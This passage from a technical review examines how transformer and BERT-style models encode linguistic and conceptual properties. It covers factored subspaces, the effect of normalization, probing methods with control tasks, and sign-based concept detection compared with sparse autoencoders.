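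The factored code loses nothing if the processes are conditionally independent, which means that once the token is known, each process can be updated without reference to the others. Formally, a token x changes the predictive vector η by multiplying it by a matrix T and rescaling the result. Conditional independence means that T is a tensor product T₁ ⊗ … ⊗ T₅, where ⊗ forms all products of the entries. If η is also such a product, then

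(η₁ ⊗ … ⊗ η₅)(T₁ ⊗ … ⊗ T₅) = η₁T₁ ⊗ … ⊗ η₅T₅

so the updated vector is a product too. The probability of any combination of states is then the five separate probabilities multiplied together, and 10 numbers determine all 242. The paper's theorem says that a linear map takes such a joint vector to a code in which every factor has its own perpendicular subspace, and that the map is reversible for vectors of this product form.

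The theorem proves that a factored code is sufficient, but not that training will produce one. To test that, Shai and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with four layers, three attention heads and 120 coordinates. They used next-token prediction, the Adam optimizer without weight decay, and sequences of eight tokens. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results. Because 120 coordinates are too few to hold the full joint code, their largest model, with 480 coordinates, is a better test. It also learned a factored code.

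Linear regression on the hidden states after the last layer recovered the predictive vectors of all five factors. Either code would allow this, so Shai and colleagues also counted dimensions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data varies most. Before training, about 100 of these directions were needed to account for 95% of the variance. The number dropped below 10 early in training and then settled at 11, whereas a joint code would have needed 135.

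To find each factor's subspace, the researchers varied that factor's symbols while holding the other four factors fixed, and recorded which directions in the hidden state changed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and the combined subspace had 12, so they shared few directions. Subspaces can share no directions and still not be perpendicular, so the researchers also measured the angles between them. The overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only in the first two components of each factor. The separation was therefore approximate, and clearest in the two dimensions per factor that the theory predicts.

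The separation was already present in the table of initial token vectors, before any attention or MLP layer. This table had about 12 dimensions of meaningful size, which matches a count of two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process.

The form of the output may help explain these results. When the factors are conditionally independent, the log-probability of the next token is a sum with one term per factor. A transformer's token scores are also sums, so its last step can use separate parts of the hidden state directly. This would make factored codes easy to learn for such data, whether or not transformers favor them in general.

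### When factoring costs accuracy

Shai and colleagues tested three kinds of data. The first, described above, had fully independent factors. For the second, they arranged the processes in a chain, so that the symbols of earlier processes affected how later ones behaved. The factors then carried information about one another, but they remained conditionally independent given the tokens. The model again used about 10 dimensions. Two aspects of a text can evidently be correlated and still have separate subspaces, so dependence between two parts of a hidden state doesn't prove that the model has blended them.

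In the last kind of data, a factored code cannot be exact. With probability ε, a random token replaces the real one, and the model cannot tell which tokens are real. Only real tokens are evidence about the factors, and each is evidence about all five. If a token correctly indicates one factor, it therefore probably indicates the others correctly too. This creates correlations that five separate predictive vectors cannot represent.

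At every noise level, from 0.1% to 50%, the models still reached about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed close to that number. From 10% upward, they gradually added dimensions, which improved their predictions. Even with 50% noise, the final spread of variance looked more like that of a factored code than that of a joint one.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias toward factoring, meaning training tends to find factored codes even when other codes would predict better. The order of learning supports this, but the number of dimensions is weaker evidence than the angles measured in the noise-free model. A low number early in training is not specific to factoring, since the noise-free model briefly used fewer dimensions than the factored code requires. The bias may partly reflect a general tendency of networks to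 learn the simplest useful patterns first and add corrections later.

The same effect appears in recurrent networks, an older design that processes tokens one at a time. A small recurrent network needed about 10 dimensions for the same independent factors. One twice as wide needed about 16, which is more than the theory predicts but far fewer than a joint code would need.

### Few directions, but not few coordinates

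A factored code could assign each factor its own coordinates, but the rotation argument gives no reason to expect this. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) suggests that it doesn't usually happen. The paper compares fully trained transformers with "random transformers", in which the attention and MLP layers keep their random starting values and only the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output are trained. With two layers and 1,024 coordinates, the random transformers reached 100% accuracy on four tasks: addition modulo 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, looking up a value earlier in a sequence, and checking whether parentheses balance.

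For each model, Zhong and Andreas measured how much of the variance in the hidden states lay in the top 10 principal components and how much lay in the 10 coordinates that varied most. These are the median shares after the last layer:

| Task | Fully trained: components | Fully trained: coordinates | Random: components | Random: coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 13.8% | 3.4% | 44.7% | 2.9% |
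| Ten-digit addition | 87.3% | 2.6% | 63.5% | 2.8% |
| Looking up a value | 47.7% | 2.8% | 21.5% | 1.6% |
| Balancing parentheses | 98.2% | 18.0% | 80.9% | 3.7% |
| Language modeling | 17.6% | 5.9% | 31.7% | 2.9% |

Principal components capture as much variance as possible by design, so they can never do worse than coordinates, but for ten-digit addition the gap was large. The top 10 principal components held 87.3% of the variance, while the top 10 coordinates held only 2.6%. If variance were spread evenly over all 1,024 coordinates, any 10 would hold about 1%. The hidden states therefore lay mostly in a small subspace that was spread across many coordinates.

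The language models, which had four layers and 512 coordinates, were a partial exception. If the variance were spread evenly, any 10 coordinates would hold about 2% of it. After the first layer, the 10 most variable coordinates held 16.4% in the fully trained model, compared with 2.9% in the random model. Training the layers evidently made some coordinates more variable than others, which may be related to the outlier dimensions described earlier.

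Concentrated variance shows that a model uses few dimensions, but it doesn't show that each dimension has its own meaning. In the random transformer trained on modular addition, for example, the vectors for the 199 numbers formed a circle in the plane of two principal components. A number's place on the circle depends on both components, so neither carries the number alone.

### How normalization couples the parts

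Even perpendicular subspaces can affect one another, because most transformers rescale the hidden state before each layer reads it. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, analyze this problem for attention. Suppose that a hidden state is the sum of two parts, x_A and x_B. A layer that reads only the first part from the normalized vector receives

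x_A / |x_A + x_B|

up to a constant factor. The numerator depends only on A, but the denominator also depends on B.

If the parts are perpendicular, with A of length 3 and B of length 4, the total length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so after normalization A has length 3/5 = 0.60. If B doubles to 8, the total becomes √(9 + 64) ≈ 8.54 and A's normalized length falls to 0.35, although A is unchanged before normalization. This affects a reading that depends on A's size, but not one that depends only on its sign, because A's direction stays the same.

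The coupling disappears if the total length never changes. Menary and colleagues show that this requires every part to be perpendicular to the others and to have a constant length, so that its values lie on a sphere around the origin. The tense and number code from the start of the report satisfies this, because each property contributes either +1 or −1 along its own direction. Because its length is fixed, a part with k dimensions can vary freely in only k − 1 of them. A part with one dimension can therefore store a yes-or-no property but not a degree, such as how formal a text is.

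A large component, the same for every token, would weaken the coupling but not remove it. If the example above had a third perpendicular part with a constant length of 12, doubling B would lower A only from 0.23 to 0.20.

Menary and colleagues looked for constant vector lengths in a small transformer trained on addition. About 90% of the vectors that attention heads used were within 20% of the median length, so the lengths were fairly close to constant. At the limits of that range, a part of fixed size would appear 17% smaller or 25% larger than usual.

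The paper then simulates interference by adding random noise to the lengths of the vectors inside attention. For heads that focused on a single token, 1% switched to a different token when the noise reached 11%, or 5.5% to 7.5% in two other versions of the model. Accuracy was more sensitive, falling by about 10% with only 1% noise in all layers, mainly through heads that spread their attention over several tokens. This shows that the model depends on accurate vector lengths, but the paper does not report real interference between subspaces.

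The coupling can also be removed by changing the architecture. If a model normalizes each vector after a head has read its subspace, the subspaces only need to be linearly independent. Such a model did about as well as the standard one on familiar addition problems (91.0% of tokens correct, against 91.4%) but worse on the most complex unfamiliar ones (46.8% against 66.7%). Evidently, a lack of clean separation between subspaces did not limit performance on this task.

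### Why natural language may factor less cleanly

Shai and colleagues chose the number of factors, made them conditionally independent, and gave every combination of symbols its own token. Huang and Hahn chose which features exclude one another. Both sets of experiments show that networks can find such structure when it exists, but not how much of it exists in language.

Ambiguity is one reason to expect less separation. In "I saw her duck", either "duck" is a noun and "her" is a possessive, or "duck" is a verb and "her" is the object of "saw". If both readings are equally likely, a factored code records a 50% chance for each role of each word. It would record the same thing if all four combinations were equally likely, including "duck" as a noun with "her" as an object. The code therefore loses the correlation between the two words' roles. Noisy tokens created this kind of correlation in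 the experiment with five factors, and models facing enough noise eventually added dimensions to recover it.

Shai and colleagues argue that large models should factor even more strongly, because a joint code grows so quickly as factors are added. Twenty factors with three states each would need 40 dimensions in a factored code and about 3.5 billion in a joint one. No real hidden state has that many dimensions, so a large model cannot store every combination. But it could keep the few correlations that matter most for prediction and factor the rest. Then only some aspects of meaning would have their own subspaces.

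## Probing studies: how many coordinates carry a linguistic property

Real language has no factors chosen in advance, so researchers label the words, for example as singular or plural, and train a probe to predict the labels from a model's hidden states. The number of coordinates the probe needs depends on how researchers choose the coordinates, which probe they use and whether they retrain it, so the count is not a simple test of whether a property has its own coordinates.

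### Choosing k of 768 coordinates

*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) distinguishes two aims of probing. Extrinsic probing tests whether a probe can predict a property from the hidden state. Intrinsic probing also tests how the hidden state encodes the property, in particular which coordinates hold it.

Most of the intrinsic studies below use versions of BERT, an early transformer that learned to fill in missing words and whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. The task is to find the k coordinates from which a probe best predicts the property in new text. There are about 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50 coordinates out of 768, too many to try. A greedy search takes much less computation because it finds the best single coordinate, then the one that helps most in combination with the first, and so on.

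Even this search is too slow with an ordinary probe, because each candidate set requires training a new one. Choosing the first coordinate requires training 768 probes, choosing the second requires 767, and choosing 50 requires 37,175 in total, for just one property in one language and one layer.

### A probe that needs training only once

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid the retraining by assuming that hidden states follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution for each value of a property. For tense, they compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix S of the hidden states of past-tense words, and do the same for present-tense words. To test a coordinate set C, they keep only the entries of μ, and the rows and columns of S, that belong to C. The result is exactly the normal distribution of those coordinates, with no further training. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value v:

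p(v | h_C) ∝ p(v) · N(h_C; μ_v,C, S_v,C)

Here h_C is the part of the hidden state in C, p(v) is how common the value is, and N is the normal density. Suppose past and present tense are equally common, and one coordinate has a mean of 1 for past-tense words and −1 for present-tense words, with a variance of 1 for both. A value of 0.5 is then about 2.7 times as likely for a past-tense word, so the probe gives the past tense a probability of 73%.

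The score for a set of coordinates C is its mutual information with the linguistic property. The estimate is the property's entropy (the uncertainty before seeing the coordinates) minus the average of −log₂ p(v | h_C) over the test data, where p(v | h_C) is the probability the probe gives the correct value v from those coordinates. Dividing by the entropy gives a normalized score, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that predicts only how common each value is.

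The Latin results show why accuracy alone can mislead. The probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common value would also have been right 65% of the time, and the normalized information was roughly zero. If 65% of words have one value and 35% have another, the entropy is 0.93 bits. Predicting those same two probabilities for every word leaves all 0.93 bits of uncertainty, so such a probe gets no information from the hidden state.

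The 2020 study compared the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context, across 36 languages. On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 coordinates provided most of the information the search could obtain, compared with about 10 for fastText. The two best fastText coordinates had a normalized information of 0.306, about twice that of the two best BERT coordinates. At 50 coordinates, the gap had shrunk to 0.053. For English tense, two BERT coordinates largely separated past from present.

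### A probe trained on many coordinate sets

Real coordinates often don't follow a normal distribution, and the Gaussian probe can then give the correct value a very low probability. Suppose that a property has two equally common values, and that a probe gives the correct value a probability of 1 for 90% of words but one in a million for the other 10%. Its cross-entropy is 0.1 × log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 2 bits. The property's entropy is 1 bit, so the estimated information is about −1 bit despite an accuracy of 90%. True mutual information is never negative, and adding a coordinate cannot reduce it, so a negative or falling estimate is a sign that the probe is failing.

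Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, replaced the Gaussian probe with a linear one that learns to work with any coordinate set. They treat the set C as a hidden (latent) variable:

p(v | h) = Σ_C p(v | h_C) p(C)

The sum runs over 2⁷⁶⁸ coordinate sets, so the method approximates it by sampling. Each training step draws five sets, replaces the coordinates outside each set with zeros, and adjusts the probe to predict the property from those that remain. One version decides separately for each coordinate whether to include it. Another, called conditional Poisson sampling, first picks the size of the set, so the probe trains on small sets as often as on large ones.

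Across 29 combinations of language and grammatical property in multilingual BERT, the conditional Poisson probe had an average normalized information of 0.18 with 50 random coordinates, while the Gaussian probe had −1.20. With all 768 coordinates, the figures were 0.71 and −1,067. The Gaussian probe still tended to have the higher accuracy, as one would expect from a probe that is usually right but far too confident when wrong.

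### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by memorizing words. The word "the" appears thousands of times in any large text, so a probe that recognizes it can learn its label. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to check for this, and several later studies adopted them. In a control task, each distinct word receives a random label and keeps it throughout the text. "Walked" might always have label 2, and "dogs" label 1. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing individual words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

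Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured selectivity for a linear probe that predicts part of speech. They joined BERT's 13 sets of hidden states, including the initial word vectors, into one list of 9,984 coordinates. With all of them, the probe reached 96.0% accuracy and a selectivity of 14.5 points, so it also predicted about 82% of the random labels correctly.

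They then ranked the coordinates by the size of the probe's weights and trained a new probe on the top 400. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 95.9%, but its selectivity rose to 31.7 points. The smaller set evidently kept the information the probe needed to predict part of speech and gave it less capacity to memorize words.

The number of coordinates needed depended on the task and on how much accuracy a researcher was willing to lose. Allowing a loss of about half a point, finding short phrases took 1,000 coordinates, and predicting each word's detailed syntactic role (CCG tagging) took 1,500. Allowing a loss of two points reduced the count to 250 for part of speech and 698 for CCG tagging.

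### When a good probe hides a bad ranking

Many intrinsic studies use the same probe to rank the coordinates and then to evaluate the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argue that this confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking. They compared three ways of ranking the coordinates of multilingual BERT:

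- The linear ranking uses the size of a linear probe's weights, much as Durrani and colleagues did.
- The Gaussian ranking is the order in which a greedy search with the Gaussian probe selects coordinates.
- The "Probeless" ranking, which they introduced, doesn't train a probe. It averages the hidden states for each value of a property and ranks coordinates by how much these averages differ.

They then gave each ranking to both a linear and a Gaussian probe. For comparison, they also tested each ranking in reverse, with the supposedly worst coordinates first, and a random order. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

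In almost half of the combinations, every ranking worked better than the random order, which worked better than every reversed ranking. The rest followed one of two other patterns. In the first, once the sets were large enough, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with a random or even reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own best ranking. In the second, the Gaussian probe did so badly that even with a random or reversed ranking, the linear probe beat it.

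Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Gaussian probe's advantage partly to memorization. The Gaussian probe had lower selectivity than the linear probe in every combination once the sets were large enough. Its advantage appeared in most part-of-speech tests, where many words, such as pronouns and determiners, belong to small classes that are easy to memorize. The Gaussian probe failed where few or none of the informative coordinates were normally distributed.

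Giving the same probe different rankings is a fairer comparison. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own on small sets of coordinates, but worse on larger ones. The Gaussian search seems good at finding a few informative coordinates but tends to miss others, including those whose values are not normally distributed. None of these tests shows whether BERT itself uses the coordinates, because testing that requires changing their values.

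### Small subspaces, large coordinate sets

A property need not line up with individual coordinates, so searching for subspaces may be more informative than searching for coordinates. Hernandez and Andreas (2021) did both in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*. For each number of dimensions *d*, they trained a linear map from BERT's 768 coordinates to *d* values, together with a small neural network that predicts the property from those values. They chose the smallest subspace whose accuracy was within 5 percentage points of the best.

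| BERT layer | Part of speech: accuracy | Part of speech: dimensions | Control task: accuracy | Control task: dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial vectors) | 81% | 4 | 77% | 26 |
| 1 | 84% | 5 | 80% | 128 |
| 4 | 88% | 6 | 80% | 128 |
| 8 | 88% | 7 | 75% | 256 |
| 12 | 85% | 10 | 68% | 256 |

Four to 10 dimensions were enough for part of speech, which has 45 possible tags in this test. The grammatical relation between two words took 5 or 6. The control task generally needed far more, so the subspaces are not small merely because BERT's hidden states vary in few directions. Some subspaces also lay inside others. For example, in many layers, about half of the dimensions of the part-of-speech subspace were enough to distinguish the different kinds of noun or verb.

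To count the coordinates a probe needs, Hernandez and Andreas then took a probe that reads a 10-dimensional subspace, set the least useful coordinate of the hidden state to zero, and repeated this until none remained. For part of speech, they could reduce every layer to 512 coordinates without a significant loss of accuracy. For grammatical relations, accuracy began to fall immediately in some layers. So the subspaces were small, but the probe used more than half of the coordinates to read them. Because the search was greedy, the true minimum could be lower.

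The figure of 512 is much higher than the average of 35 that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found, partly because predicting 45 tags is harder than predicting, say, past or present. The more important reason is probably that Hernandez and Andreas did not retrain their probe as they removed coordinates. A fixed probe combines contributions from all the coordinates it was trained on, so replacing some of them with zeros can make its predictions worse even when the remaining coordinates still contain the information.

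Results from Stańczak and colleagues suggest that this effect is large. They trained an ordinary linear probe on all 768 coordinates and then tested it on only 250 random ones. Its normalized information averaged 0.24 over the 29 combinations of language and property. When they retrained a probe for each random set of 250, which they did for six combinations, the average was 0.70. Therefore, 512 is the number of coordinates that one particular probe uses, while 35 is the number from which some probe can recover most of the available information.

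### Inflection and topics in newer models

Two studies from 2025 probe newer and much larger models, but they use the whole hidden state and do not search for sets of coordinates. They test what information can be read from that state and whether a linear boundary is enough to read it.

Li and Subramani extended their probes of English inflection to five other languages, testing 25 models in all. Accuracy was above 90% in most layers for four of these languages and about 80% to 90% for Turkish. Selectivity stayed between 40 and 60 points, so memorized words cannot explain most of the accuracy. More complex probes were less selective on average than linear ones, which suggests that much of their extra complexity goes to memorizing words.

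Li and Subramani also trained probes to identify a word's lexeme, its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Accuracy was high in early layers, but selectivity was close to zero in every layer. They attribute this to surface correlations. However, the form of a word usually determines its lexeme, just as it determines the random label in the control task, so a probe that recognizes word forms should do well on both tasks. Low selectivity shows only that the test cannot separate information about the lexeme from the word's form, not that the hidden state lacks this information.

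The lexeme became harder to read in later layers, with accuracy in Turkish falling from 95% to 25%. Inflection remained readable in the same layers, so one aspect of a word can evidently become harder to read while another stays readable.

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied a broader kind of meaning, the topic of scientific abstracts, in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*. They ran abstracts from six fields, including physics, mathematics and computer science, through 11 models with up to 24 billion parameters and recorded the hidden state of the last token. In the later layers, a flat boundary, or hyperplane, completely separated the abstracts of one field from those of the other for most of the 15 pairs of fields. The usual exception was computer science and electrical engineering.

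To check whether technical terms were responsible for the separation, they masked words in order of rarity. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable when the masking threshold reached 10%. The other pairs remained largely separable up to 50% to 60%, so the hidden state must also reflect less obvious signs of a topic.

Having thousands of coordinates makes perfect separation easier. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can separate any two groups of points if they total at most d + 1 points, unless the points are arranged in a special way. With 2(d + 1) points, it can still separate half of the possible ways to split them into two groups. For the largest model, which has 5,120 coordinates, these totals are 5,121 and 10,242 points.

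Saglam and colleagues excluded economics and quantitative finance for this reason, since each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts. They used up to 20,000 abstracts from each of the other fields, and two fields of that size are well above both limits. They also found that larger models in the same family separated topics better, which they attribute to the extra dimensions capturing more complex meaning. But extra dimensions make any two groups easier to separate, whatever the groups mean.

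Separation also does not require a large difference in meaning. The same study found that questions with a one-sentence instruction to think step by step were separable from the same questions without it more often than the scientific topics were from one another. A boundary between two groups also has only one perpendicular direction, which may reflect other differences between the groups, such as writing style.

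### Do the selected coordinates belong to the property?

Even if 35 coordinates are enough to predict grammatical number, those 35 may have no special connection to it. For example, suppose that a property t is equally often +1 and −1, and that each of 768 coordinates equals t plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. The sign of one coordinate matches t 69% of the time, the sign of the average of any 10 matches it 94% of the time, and the sign of the average of any 35 matches it 99.8% of the time. A search would correctly find that 35 coordinates suffice and that more add almost nothing, but any other 35 would work equally well.

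Comparing selected coordinates with random ones can rule out this extreme case. For the six combinations where Stańczak and colleagues retrained their probe on every random set, the average results were:

| Random coordinates | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized information | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

A random 13% of the coordinates provided nearly two-thirds of the information available from all of them, so much of the hidden state carries some information about these properties. But unlike those in the example, the coordinates are not interchangeable. Fifty random coordinates gave less than half of the available information, whereas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that 50 selected coordinates predicted a property about as accurately as the whole vector.

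How much the selection matters also depends on the task. Durrani and colleagues compared the top-ranked 20% of BERT's coordinates with a random 20% and the lowest-ranked 20%, replacing the rest with zeros:

| Task | All coordinates | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.0% | 90.2% | 28.5% | 16.9% |
| Word meaning category | 92.1% | 84.3% | 64.3% | 59.0% |
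| Short phrases | 95.0% | 89.0% | 75.8% | 66.8% |
| Detailed syntactic role | 92.2% | 75.1% | 71.1% | 59.1% |

The top coordinates predicted part of speech far better than random ones did, but they were only 4 points better at predicting detailed syntactic roles. Durrani and colleagues did not retrain the probe for this comparison, so the low scores probably understate how much information the random and bottom coordinates contain.

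Agreement between languages is better evidence that particular coordinates track a property. Antverg and Belinkov used the Probeless ranking in layer 7 of multilingual BERT and found that 70 of the top 100 coordinates for grammatical number in Spanish were also in the top 100 for French. Two random sets of 100 would share about 13 (100 × 100/768). Coordinates selected because of quirks in the Spanish data would be unlikely to reappear in French. Stańczak and colleagues also found more overlap than expected by chance among the top 30 coordinates for number in Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic.

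However, the size of the overlap depends on the ranking. The linear ranking produced less overlap, and the Gaussian ranking almost none. Greedy search may be partly responsible, because after it selects one coordinate, another with the same information adds little. If several coordinates are nearly equivalent, small differences in the data could lead the search to select different ones in each language.

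Even a coordinate that tracks number in every language could carry other properties too. If each property takes about 35 coordinates, 768 coordinates have room for only 21 such sets without overlap. The 36 languages in the 2020 study would exceed this limit with one property each, so some sets would have to share coordinates. This sharing would mix different aspects of meaning only if the sets encoded different properties, such as number and tense, rather than the same property in two languages, such as number in Spanish and French.

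Durrani and colleagues found that the top coordinates for different labels, such as parts of speech, overlapped more in BERT than in XLNet, a transformer of the same size with a different training task. Each label had fewer top coordinates in XLNet, although the two models needed about the same number for the whole labeling task. This comparison is weak evidence about independent properties, because parts of speech are mutually exclusive. A coordinate that is positive for nouns and negative for verbs would count as shared by two labels but carry only one distinction.

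More relevant evidence comes from XLM-R, another multilingual transformer, where Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 coordinates for every pair of language-property combinations, including pairs with different properties. The overlap was usually above chance and never below it, which they take as a sign that some coordinates encode several properties. But the Probeless ranking doesn't adjust for how much a coordinate normally varies, so an outlier dimension with a very wide range could appear on many lists even if it carried little information about any of the properties.

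## Reading concepts from the signs of single coordinates

The probes in the last section all required fitting to labeled examples. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) argue that many concepts can be read directly from the coordinates, without fitting. Their approach, Bag of Dims, treats each coordinate as a separate register whose sign carries content and whose size carries strength. The paper makes the strongest recent claim that the stored coordinates are enough without a learned rotation.

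### From signs to concepts

The method runs every token in the vocabulary through the model by itself, after a marker for the start of a text, and keeps only the sign of each coordinate. A researcher then picks about 50 tokens that belong to a concept, such as animals. For coordinate d, let p_in be the share of these tokens for which d is positive, and p_out the share among all other tokens. The coordinate's score is

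AUC_d = max[(1 + p_in − p_out)/2, (1 − p_in + p_out)/2]

AUC is the probability that a random animal token ranks above a random other token, with ties counted as half. A coordinate that ranks tokens at chance level scores 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1. Taking the larger of the two values allows either a positive or a negative sign to mark a concept.

A coordinate that scores at least 0.75 is "registered" for the concept, along with the sign it usually has for the concept's tokens. Another token's score for the concept is the fraction of registered coordinates that have the expected sign. If 30 out of 40 do, the token scores 0.75.

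A coordinate that is positive for 94% of animal tokens and 20% of other tokens has an AUC of 0.87. A coordinate that is positive for half of the other tokens cannot exceed 0.75, even if it is positive for every animal token. The method therefore mostly selects coordinates that have one sign for most of the vocabulary and the opposite sign for the concept. Gemma 3-4B has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so the coordinate with an AUC of 0.87 would also be positive for about 52,000 non-animal tokens, which makes its sign a poor way to detect animals.

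### What the signs can detect

Nalagatla and colleagues tested 175 concepts (171 in Mistral 7B), including physics, food, currency and conjunctions, on four language models. For 200 prompts, they also replaced every number in the final hidden state with +1 or −1 and computed next-token scores from the result. The unmodified hidden state scores 100% on this test, so the correct answer is evidently defined as the model's own top prediction rather than the true next word.

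| Model | Coordinates | Best single coordinate (mean AUC) | Signs only: first choice | Signs only: top 5 | Signs of the 800 largest: top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 0.877 | 42% | 67% | 79% |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 0.874 | 52% | 80% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.854 | 65% | 93.5% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.871 | 36.5% | 55.5% | 75.5% |

The best coordinate is chosen from thousands, so chance alone would lift its score above 0.5. With 50 tokens and evenly split signs, the best of 2,560 random coordinates should score about 0.63. In *Bag of Dims*, an earlier version of the study, Nalagatla measured this effect by running the method on 100 random sets of tokens. The 99th percentile of the resulting scores was between 0.64 and 0.69, depending on the model, and every real concept scored above it.

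That version ran each token without the start marker, and its best single coordinates averaged only 0.77 to 0.84. In Gemma, removing the marker reduced the number of concepts with a registered coordinate from 175 to 137.

Counting agreements over all registered coordinates raises the AUC to 0.998 or more. When Nalagatla and colleagues built the detectors for Gemma from 80% of each concept's tokens and tested them on the rest, the AUC averaged 0.995 against the whole vocabulary. Even at that AUC, the average held-out token would rank below about 1,300 tokens from outside its concept. Against closely related concepts, such as animals against food and body parts, the AUC ranged from 0.92 to 1.0.

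The detectors also work in running text, where other words influence the hidden state, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.95. To check that they respond to more than the token itself, the researchers collected up to 77 words with two senses and put each in two sentences, one for each sense. "Train" had the expected sign on 93% of the vehicle coordinates when it meant a vehicle and 45% when it was a verb. Across all cases, the word scored higher in the sentence with the matching sense 69% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. "Copper" was one of the failures, as it scored higher as a metal in the sentence where it had its other sense.

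The method can also find concepts without a list of words. It takes a token, collects the 60 tokens whose signs best match its own, and splits them into clusters. This produced between 37,000 and 682,000 concepts per catalog. The number depends on how readily similar clusters are merged, and the researchers do not present it as a total.

Sparse autoencoders can produce clean features even from untrained transformers, so Nalagatla and colleagues repeated their test on models with random weights. In these models, the best coordinates averaged 0.60 to 0.68, about what random sets of tokens score in a trained model. No concept reached 0.75 in Qwen or Gemma, but 11 did in Mistral.

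### Comparison with a trained sparse autoencoder

Google has released sparse autoencoders for Gemma 3-4B, including one with about 16,000 latents. On 153 concepts, the sign detectors had an average AUC of 0.990 on held-out tokens, compared with 0.971 for the best single latent in that autoencoder. The earlier version reported a much larger gap, 0.952 against 0.824, but a trained classifier combining 20 latents closed it.

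These figures compare a set of coordinates with one latent. The median sign detector used 41 coordinates, while a latent is computed from all 2,560 with learned weights.

The second comparison used whole documents, such as news articles sorted by subject. Nalagatla and colleagues built 16,000 sign concepts from the model's output matrix alone and trained a classifier on the k most useful ones, then did the same with latents. With one feature, the sign concepts reached 83.7% accuracy and the latents 89.1%. With 50, both reached about 94.5%. The comparison covered four of the benchmark's eight datasets.

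The method in this comparison subtracts an average from each coordinate before taking its sign. The average can come from single tokens or from running text, and the two choices give different signs for 48.5% of the coordinates. Using the running-text average reduced the gap at one feature from 5.9 to 1.8 points on the two datasets tested. A coordinate's sign therefore has a stable meaning only relative to a chosen zero point, and the best choice depends on the kind of text.

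### Single coordinates or coordinate sets

Each coordinate contributes separately, but the coordinates represent the concept together. Among the concepts found without labels, the median number of coordinates per concept ranged from 15 to 106 across catalogs. Such a set is also more like a direction than its description suggests. Assigning +1 or −1 to each registered coordinate and 0 to all the others gives a vector, and counting how many of a hidden state's signs match the registered ones roughly measures how far the state points along that vector.

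Changing a concept takes even more coordinates than detecting it. The researchers flipped the signs of a concept's coordinates late in the model while it processed text, leaving their sizes alone, and recorded the scores (logits) of the concept's tokens. For this test they lowered the threshold to 0.6, which brings in many more coordinates. These are averages over five concepts:

| Model | Flipped away from the expected signs | Forced to the expected signs | Same number of random coordinates flipped |
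|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | −11.5 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Gemma 3-4B | −21.8 | +1.7 | −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −5.3 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

According to Nalagatla, flipping one coordinate or a small subset had no effect. An effect appeared only past roughly 200 to 500 coordinates and grew with the size of the set. In two of the 20 cases, animals in Mistral and countries in Qwen3-32B, flipping even the full set failed.

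The middle column is meant to show that the sign matters and not the size of the change. It is a weak control for this because the most important coordinates usually have the expected sign already, so forcing that sign barely alters the hidden state. Nalagatla describes this as close to doing nothing. The comparison with random coordinates is more informative, but flipping several hundred agreeing coordinates reverses the hidden state's component along the concept's vector, which an edit along a direction in any basis could also do.

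Another control tested whether the effect was specific to one concept. Flipping a different concept's coordinates had about the same effect as flipping random ones, but only after the researchers removed the coordinates the two concepts shared. Concepts shared about 35% of their coordinates, so flipping one full set partly flipped the other. These sets are therefore not separable in the third sense given at the start of the report.

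Flipping also works only near the output. In Qwen3-32B, detection was about equally good after layers 48 and 60 (0.91 and 0.90), but flipping after layer 48 had no effect. The researchers suggest that the layers in between rebuild the concept from earlier words.

To make a model write about a concept, they added up the output vectors of the concept's tokens, took the signs of the sum, and pushed 150 to 300 inputs of the attention output matrix toward that pattern in each layer within a range. In 60% to 77% of 48 trials per model, another language model judged that the text mentioned the concept and was no less fluent than before. How well a coordinate detected a concept was almost unrelated to its role in this pattern, with rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.11. So even if one fully accepts the method, the coordinates that detect "animal" are mostly not the ones that make the model write about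 animals.

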